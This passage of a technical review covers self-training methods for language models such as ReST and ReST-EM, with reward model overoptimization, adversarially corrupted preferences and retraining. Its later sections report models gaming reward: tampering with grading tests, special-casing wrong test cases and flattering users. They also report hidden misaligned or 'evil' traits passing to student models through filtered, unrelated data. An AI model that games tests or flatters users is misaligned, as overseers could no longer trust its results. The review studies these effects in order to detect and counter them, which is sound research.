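Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, developed the standard way to measure this. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, most of which served to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized against a proxy, with either PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence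 from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also reduced overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

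The best-of-N curve also bears on the claim about offline training. Best-of-N never updates the policy, yet the gold score still falls when N is large enough, so selecting among samples from a fixed policy is enough to cause overoptimization. ReST's filter selects samples in a similar way. Under exact fitting, keeping the top 1% of a policy's outputs moves the policy by $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), about as far as best-of-270. When Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N with PPO at equal proxy scores, the curves looked broadly alike. PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score, which is evidence against a general advantage for offline selection.

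They also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far PPO moved the policy from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. This effect could also explain B-VMPO's good human ratings in the ReST experiments. Its loss includes a KL penalty towards the supervised policy, so it may have stopped closer to where the reward model was still reliable.

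Suppose the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Then only a fraction $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of any measured gain is real, or half if the variances are equal. Such noise exaggerates progress but never makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in quality mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training range, where a rule such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds.

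How much optimization a reward model can withstand depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modeled the true rewards of possible outputs as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the true gain $\Delta$ over the initial policy satisfies

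$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, more optimization cannot raise the bound.

A 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Best-of-N was then run with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts, and the highest gold score was recorded. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variance in these peak scores, against 57.1% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy, but the returns from more comparisons clearly diminish. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%.

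They advise letting the KL budget grow with $\log(pM)$. A filter that keeps a share $a$ of the samples uses a budget of $-\log a$, so under this rule, doubling the number of comparisons would justify halving the share kept. Gulcehre and colleagues instead took ReST's thresholds from a preset sequence, varying the number of steps and the starting threshold by dataset.

### When filtering stops helping

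Whether a round of filtering helps depends on the outputs that the policy currently produces. Let $h$ be the quality a human would assign, and let $F$ be 1 for outputs that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. If the policy fits the accepted samples exactly, and ignoring the small share of human translations, its average quality changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[h] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(h, F)}{P_{\text{old}}(F=1)}$$

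Quality rises only if the current outputs that pass the filter are better on average than those it rejects. A reward model can meet this condition in the first round and fail to meet it later, as in the earlier example where an exploit overtakes the good output.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, proved a similar condition for the retraining loop of Ferbach and colleagues when a corrupted reward guides some of the choices. The expected real reward keeps rising if the corrupted reward correlates positively with the real one, but may fall if the correlation is negative. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the ten image classes in a fixed order. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 25,000. With uncorrupted preferences, the generator shifted towards the favorite class. When an attack algorithm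 chose which 20% of the preference pairs to corrupt, the generator came to produce mostly the three least popular classes.

Corrupting 20% of the pairs at random did less damage. The reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs. Systematic errors, such as Metric X's occasional bonus for repetition, are therefore a greater concern than random ones, although no one designed Metric X's errors to do harm. Mixing in real images pulled the generator towards the real distribution of classes but not towards the classes that users wanted, so it did not solve the problem. Human translations in ReST's training data could likewise keep the policy near ordinary translations without correcting the reward.

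### Retraining the reward model

As a remedy, Gulcehre and colleagues proposed collecting human ratings of the latest policy's outputs between Grow steps and fine-tuning the reward model on them, but they did not test this. Gao and colleagues had estimated the benefit of such retraining for PPO. If $k$ rounds with fresh reward models divide the total distance $d$ equally, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\log k$, provided that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and distances add up. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, a third round adds another $0.41\,\beta d$, and a fourth adds $0.29\,\beta d$. Retraining does not remove errors that act like independent noise, since they affect $\alpha$.

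Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds per method. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's outputs for 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the supervised policy. Gains leveled off after three rounds, which is roughly consistent with the $\log k$ formula, and some overoptimization remained.

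Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest ones or a sample of constant size. Restarting from the supervised policy also worked much better than continuing from the latest one. Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair. In runs that continued from the latest policy, the average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round, despite the new reward models. An ensemble that averaged the scores of all the reward models so far was not significantly better than the newest one alone at this size, but ensembles improved with 160-million-parameter reward models.

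ReST continues training from its latest policy, so these findings suggest that retraining the reward model alone would not be enough. A safer version would also restart each round from the supervised policy, as ReST-EM restarts from the pretrained model. The evidence is indirect, because Wolf and colleagues used PPO, small models and simulated human labels, and some of their runs moved much further from the initial policy than one round of filtering would.

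Retraining also depends on which outputs people label, because a random sample from the current policy will contain few examples of a rare exploit. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose envelope sampling, which looks for errors in the kinds of outputs that optimization would produce. It samples from a policy already optimized against the flawed reward and gives extra weight to the less probable outputs. Experts label these outputs and the developers correct the reward before final training starts again from the original model.

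In the main test, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. A second model graded the notes for completeness and gave too much credit for invented vital signs. The researchers corrected the grader's instructions using eight labeled notes, then trained the note-writing model against the corrected grader. With notes sampled from the original model, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. With envelope samples, 1.0% did, compared with 1.6% for the untrained model. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, served as the reference judge in place of physicians.

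A second test used questions in which the user had stated a wrong belief and the grader rewarded agreement. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the uncorrected grader raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary samples, the error rate was still above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope samples brought it down to 2.1%. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers could compute the optimized policy exactly, but this also made the task much simpler than translation.

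ReST could apply the same idea with little extra work, because its stored scores can be used to identify the samples that the strictest filter would keep. An exploit that is rare among all candidates could be far more common among the samples this filter keeps, so raters would need to check fewer of them to find it.

### Putting the learned reward last

Another way to limit the damage is to optimize a learned reward only briefly. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe for training a 106-billion-parameter model. After supervised fine-tuning, the first reinforcement learning stages use rewards that are hard to game, such as automatic checks of mathematics and code. The learned reward model comes last, so the policy has less time to exploit it.

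Even so, this final stage worked only with suitable prompts. Training on one set of conversation prompts damaged coding and instruction following until the researchers removed examples with empty or degenerate responses. On a more varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The researchers also excluded agentic prompts and prompts with complex instructions, because the reward model could not reliably judge the results. The final run used 75,815 prompts and a penalty for long responses, and they released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

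On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks monitored during the stage changed by at most 1.3 points. Unlike ReST's main results, these win rates came from a judge not used in training, though it was also a language model. Chang and colleagues note that some of their conclusions about the recipe come from training experience rather than full controlled comparisons, so the gains show that a short final stage can work but not how much its position in the sequence contributed.

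## Experiments that filter by checked answers

Checking a final answer against the known one avoids relying on a learned reward model, which the policy could exploit, but it does not check the reasoning that led to the answer. In 2023, Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on three of Google's PaLM 2 language models: a small one (S), a variant of it for code (S*) and a large one (L). The training problems were 7,500 from MATH and 2,342 introductory ones from APPS.

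### Gains over human solutions

Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 percentage points for the small model (S*) and 6.34 for the large one (L), and on APPS it rose by 5.6 and 6.4 points. Yuan and colleagues had found that larger models benefited less from RFT, and Singh and colleagues interpreted their own results as showing the opposite trend. Because they tested only two model sizes and the differences were less than a point, the results are stronger evidence that the gains don't shrink with size than that they grow.

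ReST-EM also beat fine-tuning on human solutions, especially for the large model. That comparison favored ReST-EM because each problem had only one human solution but up to 10 sampled ones. For a fairer test, the researchers took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems with at least one correct sample and trained on one solution for each, the human one or a randomly chosen correct sample. Training on the model's own solutions still gave better results, and using more solutions and more rounds increased the lead. But this test left out the third of the problems that the model had not solved, where human solutions can add the most.

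Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would write itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because the small model improved more when trained on the large model's solutions than on its own. The large model's solutions covered more of the training problems. The filter also need not account for all the benefit of self-training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a method that improves code generation by fine-tuning a model on its own unchecked samples.

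Singh and colleagues found that the fine-tuned large model had a higher pass@$k$ than the original at every $k$ they tested, usually with the biggest lead at $k=1$. Filtering could have raised accuracy on single samples while making the outputs less varied, which would have lowered pass@$k$ for large $k$. Majority voting, which draws many solutions and returns the most common answer, also improved with ReST-EM, from 44.02% to 48.82% on MATH with 64 samples per problem. The original model with voting beat the fine-tuned model's best single-answer score of 41.9%, so training had captured only part of what the original model could already do with more samples.

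Accuracy improved most on problems that the original model solved 25% to 75% of the time. It improved less on problems that the model solved less than 25% of the time, which fits ReST-EM's implicit weighting towards easier problems.

The researchers also tested whether the training had weakened the models' other abilities. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, they found no major drop in performance, and the model trained on MATH improved when it reasoned step by step. On the 2023 Hungarian high school mathematics final, which they graded by hand, the large model scored higher than every model they compared it with except GPT-4.

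### Overfitting across rounds

Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy did not. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round, as did accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of programming tasks. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many problems as MATH. The EM guarantee doesn't rule this out, since it covers only the training problems.

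Later rounds could help only because they add samples. Singh and colleagues tested this by drawing three times as many solutions from the original large model and fine-tuning once. This gave 40.3% on MATH, against 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Fresh samples from an improved model therefore seem more useful than extra samples from the original, but the evidence is thin. In another experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000. The researchers suggested that variance in fine-tuning might be the cause and said that repeating the runs would cost too much. The same variance could explain part of the 1.6-point lead of three rounds over the single fine-tuning run.

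The evidence for restarting from the pretrained model is stronger. Fine-tuning the latest version of S* instead, as in ReST, gave about the same results on APPS but much worse results on HumanEval. ReST-EM also stops each round of fine-tuning when the reward on validation problems stops improving.

Without such precautions, a checked reward does not keep training stable. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin with REINFORCE on programming tasks. Although the reward was binary and came from a real check, accuracy rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero. Penalties for moving away from the earlier model did not prevent the collapse.

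### Later variants and current use

Chen and colleagues call training on self-generated data "the closest thing the field has to an industrial standard" and trace it from STaR through ReST-EM. They also warn that outsiders see only what companies publish. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, one published example, filters the outputs of a policy already improved by online reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues had proposed filtering as a substitute for online training that needs less compute.

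*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) compared filtering with online methods on 6,945 programming problems. Its filtering baseline, ReST-DPO, is ReST-EM with the loss replaced by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. The paper also introduced a hybrid, ReST-GRPO, which samples solutions in advance, drops problems where all the samples earn similar rewards, and keeps the best solution to each remaining problem. During GRPO training, the policy starts some attempts partway through these solutions and generates new endings, but it is never trained to imitate the stored solutions themselves.

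The table gives the average scores on six programming benchmarks after two rounds, in percent.

| Model | Before training | ReST-DPO | GRPO | ReST-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.3 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 49.3 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-6.7B | 48.6 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 53.1 |

GRPO beat the filtering baseline, ReST-DPO, on all four models, but by a wide margin only on Qwen3-8B. About two-thirds of that margin came from one benchmark, a 500-problem subset of APPS, where GRPO scored 40.3% and ReST-DPO 15.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the GRPO runs used two extra reward terms and ReST-DPO does not use ReST-EM's loss. The hybrid's lead over plain GRPO is better evidence, since both used those reward terms. On Llama-3-8B, the hybrid also took less computation than plain GRPO, using 1,752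 GPU-hours, including the advance sampling, compared with 2,080.

These experiments also show how much models have improved since 2023. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 78.0% on MATH before any of this training, nearly twice the best single-answer score of PaLM 2-L.

*Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) kept the EM loop but changed how the model generates its reasoning. It compared sampling without hints, STaR's retry with a hint, and putting the correct answer in every prompt. Five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters learned to predict human ratings of chatbot responses and summaries. Always showing the answer gave the highest accuracy in 22 of 25 comparisons on responses and 15 of 20 on summaries.

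This seems to contradict Singh and colleagues, who rejected hints, but the tasks differ. A human rating is hard to guess and easy to justify once known, and Lee and colleagues say they would not expect giving the model the answer to help much in complex mathematics. They also measured whether the predicted rating was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Their sampling without hints drew only one attempt per question in each round. Allowing up to five sometimes helped but did not close the gap with hinted sampling.

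### Right answers from wrong reasoning

False positives, which reach the right answer through bad reasoning, are the most direct way for faulty outputs to pass a correctness check. Singh and colleagues saw more of them when the prompt included the answer as a hint, but gave no rate for the increase. It happens because a model that has the answer can write any argument and end it with the right number. Without the hint, bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, which the filter rejects.

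Even without hints, accepted solutions to hard problems are more likely to be flawed. Suppose the model reaches the right answer by luck or flawed reasoning in 1% of its samples on every problem. If it solves a problem soundly 50% of the time, about 2% of the accepted solutions are flawed. If it solves a problem soundly only 1% of the time, half of them are. STaR gives hints on exactly the problems the model has just failed. Measures that give hard problems more weight, such as ReST-EM's cap of 10 solutions per problem or the log-pass-rate objective, also raise the share of flawed solutions in the training data.

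Even a small share of flawed training examples may matter. In *Countdown-Code*, models can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the test that grades it. The true answer is easy to verify separately, so the researchers could count how often models cheated. Models could learn to cheat when 1% of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning contained cheating. Those examples came from another model and involved deliberate tampering, so the 1% figure may not apply to ordinary reasoning mistakes.

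One remedy is to check the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Chen and colleagues describe ReST-MCTS*, which uses tree search to estimate the value of each step and selects training data by those estimates. They rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable filters, because these accept only valid proofs, and test suites for code second. Test suites are reliable for the cases they cover, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

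### Reward hacking learned from correct outputs

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports that reward hacking can increase even when the filter makes no mistakes about the final output. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest solution fails that test, while a hack adds a special case to pass it.

They sampled solutions with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. The model hacked 28% of the time. They then drew 10 samples per problem, selected honest solutions and removed any remaining hacks, using a language model judge and a manual check. The manual check caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples.

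When the researchers trained the model on these examples with the hack-encouraging prompt still in place, it hacked less on new problems of the same type. When they removed that prompt before training, it hacked significantly more than before, although every training example ended in an honest solution. They attribute this increase to the reasoning before the code. Half of the examples mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Because the examples no longer included a prompt that called for this reasoning, the model learned to think about passing tests without being asked.

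Training other models on the same data helped distinguish this explanation from a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers did not train on the code without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation. They also tested only one kind of task, and they think the mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today.

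The most important difference here is that ReST-EM uses the same worked examples in the prompt for sampling and training, as in the condition where hacking fell. STaR's hints match the harmful condition, because the model reasons with the answer in view and then trains on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt. The method of Lee and colleagues does this for every example. A ReST-EM variant would run the same risk if it used a special prompt to get more correct samples and then dropped that prompt for training.

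In another respect, ReST-EM is more exposed to reward hacking, because it accepts any solution that passes the tests, whereas the study filtered for honest behavior. If one of a problem's test cases were wrong, ReST-EM would reject the honest solutions and train on solutions that hack the tests.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* uses the effect to counter specification gaming. The model generates outputs under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. This kept models from learning to special-case code for incorrect tests, overwrite evaluation functions, flatter users, or satisfy grading criteria at the expense of quality. ReST-EM could adopt the method by changing the prompts it uses for generation and training, without changing the reward.

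### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data that contain no visible trace of it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only outputs made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. When the animal was the wolf, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers to questions about its preferences, compared with 8.9% before training.

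Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the transfer works most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model. ReST-EM has this structure from its second round on, because it trains the pretrained model on outputs from a fine-tuned version of that same model. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar setup with a harmful trait. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give bad advice, then trained fresh copies of the original models on the fine-tuned models' responses to harmless prompts. The copies also became misaligned. The effect was weaker with supervised fine-tuning, which ReST-EM uses, than with distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to tokens.

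More data can strengthen the effect. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), students learned from the filtered, off-topic outputs of a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. The students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test questions after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control student. A round of ReST-EM on MATH can supply up to about 50,000 examples (about 5,000 solved problems with at most 10 solutions each), so its datasets are large enough for such effects.

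In all these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher a trait through a prompt or fine-tuning. Nobody does this in ReST-EM, so an unwanted trait would have to come from false positives, the sampling prompt or accidental drift. If one arose, the next dataset could carry it past the restart. A correctness filter would stop it only if solutions with the trait failed more often. Singh and colleagues looked for damage using benchmarks that measured ability, so they would probably have missed a change in preferences or values.

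Researchers still disagree about how robust the transfer is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model's weights. The effect was strongest at medium add-on sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context, since the student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training did so only 12.9% of the time without it. A trait acquired through ReST-EM might likewise appear mainly when the prompt includes the worked examples.

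Hu and colleagues trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and got transfer in models that had previously shown none. This is evidence against treating transfer as purely a LoRA effect. They could also identify the teacher's trait from datasets that had not changed the student, so a failed transfer does not mean that the data are clean.

Their detection method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that would make the original model likely to produce the dataset. It first learns a prompt made of numerical vectors, then asks the model to put this prompt into words, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. On number sequences from animal-loving teachers, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for the best earlier method. ReST-EM's developers have the original model and every accepted solution, so they could run SALVE before each Improve step.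 But it has not been shown to find traits that arise by accident, and the large, intended change in how the model solves problems might hide a small, unwanted one.

Nief and colleagues also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who eliminated the transfer by excluding from training the tokens on which teacher and student would make different predictions. This would be harder to use in ReST-EM, because the tokens on which the improved policy and the pretrained model disagree also carry much of what the loop is meant to teach. Repairing the model afterwards looks more practical. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on well-behaved responses restored alignment, even when those responses involved a different subject and kind of task from the ones that had caused the problem.
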